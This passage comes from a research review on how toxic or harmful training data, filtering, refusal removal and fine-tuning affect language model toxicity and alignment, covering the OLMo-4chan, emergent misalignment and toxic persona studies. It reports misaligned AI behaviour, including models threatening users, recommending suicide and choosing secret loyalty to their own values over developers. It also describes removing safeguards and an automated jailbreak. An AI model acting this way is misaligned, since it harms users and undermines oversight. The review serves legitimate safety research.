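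If those figures hold up, a change in pretraining can still have an effect after tuning, at least in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. But the method requires toxic text in the corpus to train against, so it does not support removing that text.

Developers can also rewrite toxic text. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite a collection of hateful statements in civil terms, then trained several existing models further on the results. The toxicity probability of one of them, GPT2-XL, fell from 0.42 to 0.18. This is evidence that extra training on civil text makes an existing model more civil. The study didn't change GPT2-XL's original training text, so it doesn't show how the model would have behaved if it had never been trained on abuse. Shao and colleagues used the classifier Detoxify both to choose among candidate rewrites and to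 score the finished models, which may have made the method look better than it is.

### What filtering costs

In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, filtering out toxic documents made models worse at recognizing toxic text, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them for moderation. It also lowered most scores on question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity. The table shows the average change in those scores for models trained on parts of C4, compared with a model trained on all of it.

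| Documents removed | Share of C4 left | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7 |

For the last row, the researchers reversed the filter to remove the least toxic documents. These models were also the best at recognizing toxicity on every test set.

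Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the lower scores may simply reflect the smaller amount of training text. That is probably not the whole explanation, because a separate filter for low-quality text removed 54% of C4 and the average score still rose slightly. But removing bad text should lower scores less than removing good text, and much of the toxic text was good. Documents with high toxicity scores had higher measured quality than documents with low ones. In the Pile, books were the most toxic category and also the most readable. A toxicity filter can catch crime novels with profane dialogue as well as forum rants.

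Leaving books out of the Pile reduced toxic output more than leaving out any other part, while leaving out the social category had almost no effect. But that category made up only about 1% of the corpus, so the result is weak evidence about a model trained heavily on forum posts.

The models that generated toxic text in these tests had no safety tuning. On this evidence alone, a developer would have to choose between a more civil model and a more capable one. The next experiment tested whether safety tuning changes that choice.

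### OLMo-1B with and without 4chan

For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, a team at Harvard trained a series of OLMo-1B models from scratch. Every model received the same amount of clean text from C4. The team varied the share of posts from the /pol/ corpus from 0% to 25%, in steps of five percentage points, so the training data totaled between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice with different random starting points.

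The amount of clean text stayed constant, so any harm from the 4chan posts could not be due to a shortage of other text, which was the problem with Longpre and colleagues' result. The 4chan posts did little damage to general ability. On MMLU, the test of exam questions, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so none of these models had much general ability to lose. Their ability to recognize toxic statements improved steadily as the share of 4chan text grew.

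The team then gave the models 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts and scored the output with Perspective on a scale from 0 to 100. They tried several ways of making the models less toxic:

- They put an instruction to be respectful and unbiased in the prompt.
- They used supervised tuning on general instruction data.
- They used DPO on a general collection of preference pairs.
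- They used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. For this they chose 30 of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, and pushed their activations away from a direction associated with toxicity.

The table compares the clean model with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan text. The last two columns give the average next-token loss on ordinary web text, where a higher loss means a worse language model.

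| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
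| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the clean model, especially on RealToxicityPrompts. After each treatment, it was less toxic than the clean model. The gap was about two points after supervised tuning, but after DPO it was 11 points on ToxiGen and nearly 17 on RealToxicityPrompts.

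The DPO result is the most relevant to commercial chatbots because DPO is a standard way to tune them. It also involved almost no trade-off, since the losses of the two tuned models differed by only 0.02.

### The proposed explanation

The Harvard team's explanation is that a model can avoid toxicity more easily if it has a clear internal representation of it. A neural network represents many concepts, or features, as directions in the space of its activations. It usually has more features than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The team measures the entanglement of feature i as

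E_i = max_{j≠i} |v_i · v_j|

where v_i is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. The product v_i · v_j is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Entanglement is therefore 0 if a feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

Suppose a network has to fit three features into two dimensions. If it spreads them out evenly, their lines are 60 degrees apart and each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. If it instead puts two of them 30 degrees apart and the third at 75 degrees to both, the third feature's entanglement falls to 0.26 and that of the other two rises to 0.87.

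Entanglement matters for steering because pushing the activations by an amount a along v_i also moves them by a · (v_i · v_j) along v_j. If toxicity were one of the two crowded features in the example, each push would also move the activations 87% as far along a neighbouring feature, which might be something useful such as the ability to discuss religion. If toxicity were the third feature, the figure would be only 26%.

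To test whether more data reduces entanglement, the team trained tiny networks on artificial sequences. The networks had 12 features to fit into four dimensions. With N features and M dimensions, the highest entanglement in the network can't be lower than

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) · M))

which is 0.43 in this case. The team made four of the features rare in the training data and repeated each run ten times. The rare features were more entangled than the others, whose entanglement averaged about 0.8. As the team made them more common, their entanglement fell towards that level.

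C4 contains little toxic text, so by analogy toxicity should be a rare and badly entangled feature in a model trained only on C4. The team checked this indirectly in OLMo-1B by training a probe on each attention head to tell toxic from harmless statements. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the C4-only model, and more heads had unusually high accuracy. Of the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxic direction, about 6 were toxic in the C4-only model and 11 in the 4chan model.

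These checks fit the explanation but don't establish it. An accurate probe shows that a head separates toxic from harmless text, but not that the toxic direction overlaps less with other features. The losses in the table even seem to be evidence against the explanation. Medium steering raised the clean model's loss by 0.12 and the 4chan model's by 0.23, and strong steering raised them by 0.28 and 0.61. If toxicity were less entangled with other features in the 4chan model, shifting both models' activations by the same amount should have raised the 4chan model's loss less. However, the same strength setting may have shifted one model's activations further than the other's.

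A fairer comparison uses steering strengths that did similar damage to each model. The 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 under medium steering, and the clean model had a loss of 2.88 under strong steering. At those settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). The evidence for steering a 4chan-trained model therefore comes largely from one of the two test sets. The DPO result is stronger because it held on both.

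The explanation is also plausible for DPO. In Lee and colleagues' study, DPO shifted the model's internal state away from a toxic region, and a more distinct region should be easier to avoid. Supervised tuning may have gained so little because, unlike DPO, it doesn't give the model bad replies to move away from, but the experiment did not test this.

### How far the OLMo result goes

The strongest steering seriously damaged the model's ability to predict text, raising its perplexity from 14 to about 25 (a loss of 3.23). Its ToxiGen score of 2.63 is less impressive if the model also writes much worse.

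Under steering, toxicity was lowest with 10% 4chan text and rose again above that, although it stayed below the clean model's level. DPO showed a similar pattern, with RealToxicityPrompts scores of 19.85 at 5% 4chan text, 13.02 at 10%, 13.19 at 15% and 15.97 at 20%. The team calls 10% a sweet spot for models and corpora of this size and advises developers to find their own figure by experiment. Nobody has shown whether a model a hundred times larger would have a sweet spot, or where it would be.

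These models had a billion parameters and were trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens. A clean corpus of that size may contain too few examples of abuse for a model to learn a clear representation of it, but a filtered corpus of several trillion tokens could contain plenty. In that case, the benefit of adding 4chan text would shrink as the corpus grew. The explanation about rare features suggests this, because it implies that a model needs enough examples of abuse from any source.

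It is also unclear how well the team tuned the clean model. DPO lowered its score on RealToxicityPrompts by only 1.5 points. Yang and colleagues, who used preference pairs about toxicity, cut the average toxicity of four ordinary base models by at least half. Their prompts and classifier were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that DPO can make a model much less toxic without adding 4chan text to its training data. With preference pairs about toxicity, the clean OLMo might have matched the model trained with 4chan text.

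The series also lacks a model trained on extra civil forum posts in place of the 4chan posts, so some of the benefit could come from training on more conversation of any kind. The improvement in recognizing toxicity makes this explanation less likely, but only a direct comparison could rule it out.

The team also ran one test of harmful compliance, using an automated attack that searches for character strings that make a model comply with a harmful request. Across 200 requests without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 4chan model. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. This 15-request difference could be chance, and the 4chan model may have complied less often partly because steering had made it less coherent.

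The experiment shows that toxic training text doesn't always leave a tuned model more toxic. It doesn't justify adding 4chan posts to a commercial model's training text, and anyone who also released the base model would be releasing the more toxic version.

### Safety pretraining and harmful compliance

Three other studies are relevant to filtering, but none of them measured toxic language. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) measured compliance with harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured knowledge related to biological weapons. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model picks an action that an AI system should not take.

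Maini and colleagues scored web documents for harm from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of them. One model was trained only on documents that scored 0. Others were also trained on rewritten versions of the more harmful documents. For example, a caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was. They turned the worst documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into short moral lessons.

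The researchers then gave all the models the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples. Immediately afterwards, every model complied with almost none of the harmful requests, regardless of its pretraining data. Compliance rates differed only after the researchers trained the models a little further on school mathematics, which is harmless but weakens safety tuning. The table shows how often the models complied after this further training.

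| Pretraining text | Harmful compliance after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score 0 plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen harmful patterns does not learn how to respond to them. That would fit the OLMo result, but the evidence is the five-point difference between the first two rows, and filtering may have removed useful text along with the harmful text. The lower rows better support a different claim, that showing a model harmful subjects together with good responses helps. Raw 4chan posts contain few good responses, so this finding doesn't apply to them.

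The researchers reduced compliance to about 8% by also marking harmful passages with a special tag during pretraining and steering the model away from text likely to carry the tag. When they introduced the tag only during instruction tuning, compliance was about 30%, so the timing of safety training seems to matter even when the content is similar.

The near-zero scores after safety tuning are the relevant ones for someone who uses the model as its developer released it. The pretraining text made no visible difference on those tests, but it began to matter once further training had disturbed the safety tuning.

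### Filtering knowledge and filtering propensity

Filtering worked much better for O'Brien and colleagues, who wanted to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, about twenty times as much text as the OLMo models received. Their software flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. One version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another, a classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones.

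The filtered models did poorly on a multiple-choice test of the dangerous material and about as well as the unfiltered one on everything else. Their ignorance withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subjects, more than ten times what earlier methods based on tuning could resist. However, a filtered model could use the missing information if somebody pasted it into the prompt.

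O'Brien and colleagues noticed that this seemed to contradict the results for toxicity and compliance. They also tested versions of Maini and colleagues' filtered model and found that it did not consistently resist harmful further training better than unfiltered models. They speculate that filtering works for knowledge, meaning precise facts that appear in a small number of documents, but not for propensities. These are tendencies, such as being rude or trying to help with any request, that do not depend on particular facts.

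For example, a model that was never trained on a bakery's secret recipe can't recite it, however much someone changes its tuning. But it could easily insult the baker, because that takes only ordinary words such as "bread" and "disgusting" and some knowledge of how people quarrel, which it could learn from novels, film reviews and court reports. Removing every document that could teach a model to be rude would mean removing a large part of literature.

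Two earlier results support this distinction. Books were the most toxic part of the Pile, and the OLMo model trained without 4chan posts still scored 41.40 on ToxiGen, compared with 49.50 for the one trained on 10% 4chan data. Most of the untreated model's toxicity was therefore present without 4chan, although the ToxiGen prompts encouraged toxic output.

Writing a rude message depends mostly on a model's propensity, while giving working instructions for a weapon requires both knowledge and a willingness to comply. A model trained on filtered text might try to help with the weapon and fail, which a count of refusals would not show.

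Forum slang may be another mixed case. The code words that /pol/ users have for Jewish people are facts about a particular community. A model that had never seen them probably couldn't use them, and it would also have trouble recognizing them in other people's posts. This could partly explain why filtered models are worse at detecting toxicity, but none of these studies tested coded language separately.

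### Text about AI systems

Tice and colleagues suspected that a model might learn to behave like the treacherous machines in the fiction and AI safety research it is trained on, a propensity that has little to do with abuse. To test this, they removed most discussion of AI, including stories about hostile robots, from the training corpus of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. For other models, they kept the whole corpus and added invented documents about AI systems that behave well or badly.

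Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Choosing secret loyalty counts as misaligned. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned action before and after standard supervised tuning followed by DPO.

| Training text | Before tuning | After tuning, no system prompt | After tuning, system prompt "You are an AI assistant." |
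|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 41% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Stories of bad AI added throughout | 51% | 27% | 27% |
| Stories of bad AI added only near the end | 67% | 45% | 47% |
| Stories of good AI added throughout | 9% | 13% | 12% |

Filtering lowered the figure by 14 points before tuning. After tuning, the difference was 4 points without a system prompt and 10 with one, so tuning reduced the effect of filtering but did not always remove it. Adding good examples worked much better than filtering. The researchers had written these examples about the same scenarios as the test questions, but the improvement also appeared on a second set of questions for which they had written no examples.

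The models trained with added stories of bad AI are the closest parallel to the Harvard experiment with OLMo and 4chan. When the stories ran through all of pretraining, the model was worse than the unfiltered one before tuning and better after it, as in that experiment. Tice and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may be at work. When the stories appeared only in roughly the last tenth of pretraining, the model was worse both before and after tuning. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but the gap between early and late exposure was nearly 20 points.

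The timing matters for most of the models that people call 4chan models. The Harvard team mixed 4chan posts into the corpus from the start, but GPT-4chan and Yotsuba were trained on them only after their starting models had finished pretraining. If late exposure to abuse works like late exposure to stories about bad AI, those models might be less civil after tuning than a tuned GPT-J or Qwen that was never trained on /pol/. Nobody has yet tuned both versions of either model, with and without the 4chan training, and compared their toxicity.

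## What happens when safety tuning is removed or weakened?

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that anyone who downloads a safety-tuned model can train it further, and that the original developer has no control over the result. Some people do so to stop the model from refusing requests. Others weaken its safety tuning by accident while teaching it something harmless. Refusals and civility don't always disappear together. One model stayed almost as civil as before after somebody removed its refusals, while others became several times more toxic after training on harmless instructions.

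### Uncensored models

*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) found that deliberately removing safeguards made all six models tested refuse less often and, in many cases but not all, made them better at helping with harmful tasks.

Models labeled "uncensored" don't always comply with unsafe requests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey in which Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 such models on Hugging Face and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Zhao and Dong's Jinx model, which refused nothing in its tests, is therefore not typical. Some refusals may also be harder to remove than others. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that models whose pretraining text included refusals and other safety material kept more of their refusals after an attempt to remove them.

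There is much less evidence on whether uncensored models are also more abusive. Hawkins and colleagues gave two popular uncensored models the same 2,400 prompts they had used to compare base and tuned models. The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs.

| Model family | Base | Tuned by its developer | Uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

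The uncensored Llama was about as toxic as its base model. The uncensored Gemma was far less toxic than its base model and produced only about five more toxic outputs than Google's tuned version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the people who uncensored the two models may have used different data, but the documentation doesn't show whether they did. Another possibility is that the change to Gemma affected little besides refusals, while the change to Llama also overwrote what the model had learned about civil language. The prompts could also matter, because most of them are the first halves of sentences. If a model seldom refuses to complete a sentence, removing its refusals would have little effect on its score in this test. With only one uncensored variant per family, no one can tell which explanation is right. Applying the same change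 to both models and scoring them again would help.

A variant's stated purpose was a poor guide to its toxicity. A version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini whose name did not suggest uncensoring also reached 10.0%, up from 3.5% for Microsoft's original. On the 1,000 severe prompts, Llama 3.1 scored 7.2%, while a German variant scored 5.7% and a Chinese one 10.2%. None of the community models came with safety results, so people who downloaded them were not told whether toxicity had changed.

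A model can also lack refusals because its developer never trained them in. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes an internal version of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained on data without refusals and rewarded for answering every request. On 44 prompts chosen to bring out malicious answers, 7% of its replies showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. About half of these recommended suicide to someone who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life. Most of the others were reckless instructions or lists of insults that nobody had requested.

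These failures occurred in only a few areas, and the model was not generally malicious. But its training had included answering requests for cruel insults, and the researchers think this kind of training also affected its responses to prompts that did not ask for anything harmful. Training a model to comply with every request can therefore affect how politely it responds, even if removing refusals from Gemma apparently did not.

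### Harmless fine-tuning

Hawkins and colleagues tested whether further training can weaken safety tuning by accident. They trained six tuned models for one pass through Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 instructions and answers from the software company Databricks. Dolly covers ordinary tasks such as answering questions and summarizing text, and contains no intentionally toxic material. The table gives the percentage of toxic outputs at each stage. It has no base figures for the Phi models because Microsoft has not released their base versions.

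| Model | Base | Tuned by its developer | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9 | 6.4 |

Google's two models had produced the least toxic output, and their toxicity increased the most. Gemma-2B's output became eight times as toxic as before, and Gemma-2-2B's ten times. The toxicity of Llama 2's output hardly changed, but it was the highest to begin with.

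Gemma-2-2B appears in both experiments and is the clearest example that a model's refusals and its civility can change separately. The deliberately uncensored version was toxic 0.8% of the time, compared with 6.0% for the version trained on Dolly, which nobody had tried to make less safe. Since training on Dolly did make Gemma less civil, the uncensored version's civility can't be explained by Gemma being especially hard to disturb.

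Hawkins and colleagues offer two explanations for the Dolly results but test neither. Training on Dolly may have undone the models' safety tuning, in which case their toxicity should return towards the base model's rate. If the models instead learned patterns from the Dolly data, they should all end up with similar toxicity rates.

The table partly supports both explanations, and both processes may have contributed. The rates for Llama 3.1 and Gemma-2-2B returned most of the way to their base rates, as expected if the models were forgetting their safety tuning. But Gemma-2B's rate went well past its base rate, and Llama 2's moved slightly away from its own. The rates also became more alike, ranging from 0.6% to 6.3% before training on Dolly and from 5.8% to 8.8% after it, which fits the second explanation better. Training the base models on Dolly too would show how it affects models with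 no safety tuning to forget.

The effect also appears in answers to harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on the Dolly dataset, gave it harmful requests, and scored the toxicity of the answers that were not refusals. In one answer the model threatened to kill the user for voting in an election, and in another it insulted the user's anatomy. The researchers saw no answers like these before the extra training. GPT-4o mini still refused more often than the open models in the study, so counting only refusals could have made it look fairly safe.

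### Emergent misalignment

Training on Dolly, a harmless dataset, made some models more toxic. Training on a narrow set of bad answers can also make a model give harmful answers on other subjects, an effect that Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment. In 2025 they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

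Orgad and colleagues count a reply as emergent misalignment only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training data. If a model was trained on risky financial advice, a recommendation to poison a neighbour's dog would count, but a recommendation to make a reckless investment would not, because the model was trained to give that kind of advice.

Wang and colleagues found the same effect outside code. They had GPT-4o write questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when trained on the incorrect answers but not when trained on the correct ones. When asked how to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

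The version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so safety training gave no real protection in this experiment. Tice and colleagues ran similar tests on all four of their main models, and even the one that started out better behaved, after training on many stories about well-behaved AI, became misaligned.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, checked how much of the damage comes from further training of any kind by training four models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. On a scale where 100 is fully aligned, GPT-4.1 fell from 93.3 to 41.9 after training on insecure code but scored 93.6 after secure code. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B fell from 93.1 to 61.0 after insecure code and to 82.1 after secure code, so part of its decline apparently had nothing to do with the security flaws.

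Most of these tests concern malicious intent. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) provides more direct evidence on abusive language. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code. They used 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes and dangerous advice, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Rescaled to 0–1, the average score rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after training on the wrong answers and to 0.39 after training on the code.

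These numbers look worse than a typical conversation would, because the researchers kept only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt. As with expected maximum toxicity, a few bad replies can produce a high score. The comparison between models is still informative because every model gave ten replies per prompt.

Researchers disagree about how easily the damage can be repaired. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it in GPT-4o with fewer than 200 correct examples. When Vaugrante and colleagues retrained their models on correct answers, average harmfulness fell only to 0.43 for the trivia models and 0.24 for the code models. The largest trivia model recovered much better than the smaller ones, with its score falling from 0.80 to 0.18, so model size may explain some of the disagreement. Keeping the worst of ten replies would also reveal leftover problems that an average would miss.

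### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-4o's internal activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. This one had 2.1 million features and was trained on activations from the GPT-4o base model, before the harmful fine-tuning.

For each feature i they computed the change in average activity on the test prompts,

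Δᵢ = Zᵢ(after fine-tuning) − Zᵢ(before fine-tuning)

and kept the 1,000 features that had risen most. A feature could rise without causing anything, so they used activation steering to strengthen or weaken these features one at a time. Ten of them had a particularly strong effect on misalignment. The strongest responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters in web text, and to prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others concern sarcasm and satire.

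Strengthening the toxic persona feature made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. The feature's activity also rose more in every misaligned model in the main comparison than in any aligned one. This rise was already noticeable when only 5% of the training answers were bad, before any misalignment appeared in the replies.

From this, Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including nasty ones. Training can make bad car advice more likely by strengthening a nasty character who would give it, but that character would also recommend robbing banks. This fits the account by Marks and colleagues, in which a base model learns to simulate the people who wrote its training text.

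Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a general evil character. They measured each test prompt's distance from the centre of the training data in the base model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was to the centre, the more evil the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also found no single direction of misalignment shared between misaligned models.

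Studies so far have found that bad behaviour depends on a prompt's distance from the training data, and that weakening one feature improves answers on many subjects. The first result is hard to explain if training simply switches on one evil character, and the second if bad behaviour only spreads to similar prompts. Costa and Vicente suggest a third explanation, that a misaligned model becomes worse at keeping characters distinct. When they had GPT-4o answer a questionnaire in the roles of 100 different people, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code. It also rose to 48% after training on secure code, so harmful content can account for only part of the change.

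### Human-written web text

In all these experiments, a language model wrote the bad answers or other software generated them from templates or prompts. People, however, write most of the abuse on forums. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text written by people has the same effect.

The study first reproduced emergent misalignment in four tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The training data paired questions with subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model then answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each. GPT-4o mini scored every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

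Between 16.67% and 35% of the replies were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject. When the models were trained on good advice in the same subjects, at most 0.42% of replies were misaligned.

The team then searched for features like OpenAI's toxic persona. Of 126 candidates, 25 caused misalignment when strengthened, and one in Gemma 3 produced it in 62% of replies. Features picked at random from those that had shifted during training almost never caused it. To find text that might have taught the models these features, the researchers ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each feature. The top documents were mostly blogs, political opinion posts and fan pages about fictional characters. Many involved villains or domination, and others shared only a mocking tone.

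Finally, they trained models on this material in two forms. For the human-written version, they chose 1,000 of the documents, had a language model write a matching question for each, and removed web clutter but otherwise kept the original text. For the synthetic version, GPT-4o mini wrote new questions and answers, using each document only as inspiration.

Three models trained on the human-written version, under several training settings, gave misaligned replies 0.42% to 4.58% of the time. With the synthetic version, the rate reached about 11%. The fair comparison is between these two results, because the 16.67% to 35% range came from training on advice about other subjects, with more than five times as many examples.

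Human-written text also made the models much less coherent, which complicates the result because an incoherent reply can't count as misaligned, however nasty it is. The table compares models trained with the same settings on 1,000 examples. The last column shows the share of misaligned replies divided by the share of replies that were not incoherent.

| Model | Training text | Misaligned | Incoherent | Misaligned, as a share of the rest |
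|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Human-written | 2.29% | 73.33% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Synthetic | 6.25% | 16.25% | 7.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Human-written | 4.58% | 32.08% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Synthetic | 10.42% | 9.58% | 11.5% |

Excluding incoherent replies, the advantage of synthetic text over human-written text disappears in Gemma 2 and shrinks in Gemma 3, so human-written text may have had more of an effect than the headline rates indicate. However, randomly chosen human-written documents produced much the same pattern as those about villains and domination. This suggests that the effect came from general damage caused by training on web pages, rather than from anything the models learned from the villains.

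The subject did matter with synthetic text. Gemma 3's misalignment rate was 3.96% with examples inspired by random documents and 10.42% with examples inspired by the selected documents. Vetter and colleagues conclude that harmful subject matter is not enough and that the form of the text is also important. They can't say whether this is because the text properly answers a question or because of how language models phrase things. Testing human-written answers to the same questions would help separate the two explanations.

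Wang and colleagues had reached a similar result with GPT-4o. They trained it on several human-written datasets, including insecure code and wrong answers to math problems. When they excluded models that had become too incoherent, misalignment stayed below 1%, and the toxic persona feature was barely active. Models trained on faulty data did only slightly worse than those trained on sound data, and not consistently.

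Some of the replies that did count as misaligned were closer to bad jokes. One model, trained on harmless Python code, was asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn. It suggested a polite request, then a sign, and finally urinating on the lawn every morning to assert dominance. Wang and colleagues think this differs from emergent misalignment, but they do not rule out that training on more clearly malicious human text could cause emergent misalignment.

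### What this means for forum posts

None of this makes raw forum posts safe to train on. Vetter and colleagues tested whether a model becomes malicious on subjects unrelated to its training, but a model trained on forum posts can be abusive even if it doesn't. When GPT-4chan answered "hi" with a racist rant, it was imitating its training data. The idea of emergent misalignment is also hard to apply to a corpus like /pol/, because users there discuss almost everything, which leaves few unrelated subjects to test.

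The experiment also differs from the making of a 4chan model in scale and starting point. Vetter and colleagues trained tuned assistants on at most 1,000 web documents, none chosen for coming from 4chan, while Kilcher trained a base model on more than 130 million posts. Training on so few documents mostly made the assistants ramble, which is little evidence of what would happen with enough data to replace their style altogether.

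The closest test of forum text is in *The Moltbook Files* (2026), which mainly studies Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers trained models on Moltbook posts and, for comparison, on the same amount of Reddit text. Alignment scores fell to between 70% and 80% with Moltbook, and Reddit had a similar effect. Truthfulness also fell by similar amounts with both, much as it did in Yotsuba. So posts by people on a fairly ordinary forum can worsen a model's answers. However, the models with a medium amount of adaptation were the most misaligned, so more training did not steadily make things worse. A lower alignment score could also come from carelessness or from the flippant tone of many Reddit comments, so it doesn't show that a model has acquired a malicious character.

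The evidence suggests that training a polite assistant on a modest number of nasty posts does not reliably make it malicious on every subject. Training on the same posts might be riskier if a language model first rewrites them as neat questions and answers. This could matter for models like Assistant_Pepe, whose "negativity bias" may come partly from examples written to produce it.

The starting model may also matter. When Wang and colleagues trained the version of GPT-4o without refusals on harmless human-written data, its misalignment rose to as much as three times the original 7%, while its replies stayed coherent. The bad replies were mostly of the same kinds as before, so the training seems to have amplified faults the model already had. Assistant_Pepe_8B also started from a model with its refusals removed, but nobody has measured whether forum posts had the same effect on it.

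## How much do the prompt and the format change the comparison?

Rewriting the system prompt is often enough to make a safety-tuned model abusive without retraining it, and a different rewrite can make the model more civil than before. The instructions researchers put around a test sentence can widen, close or reverse the gap between two models.

### InstructGPT under three instructions

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues ran an early test of how the prompt affects the comparison, using GPT-3 and InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version. They drew 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, spread evenly from harmless to very toxic. Each model received every prompt in three forms: alone, after an instruction to complete the sentence respectfully, and after an instruction to be as offensive as possible. The models always picked the most probable token, and Perspective scored the outputs. The table gives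 average toxicity for the versions with 175 billion parameters, including one with only supervised tuning.

| Instruction | GPT-3 | Supervised tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3. Its average toxicity was 16% lower than GPT-3's when both were told to be respectful, and 40% higher when both were told to be offensive. The InstructGPT paper's headline claim of about 25% fewer toxic outputs applies only to the respectful condition. Human raters judged outputs for 1,729 of the prompts, with and without the respectful instruction, and found the same pattern.

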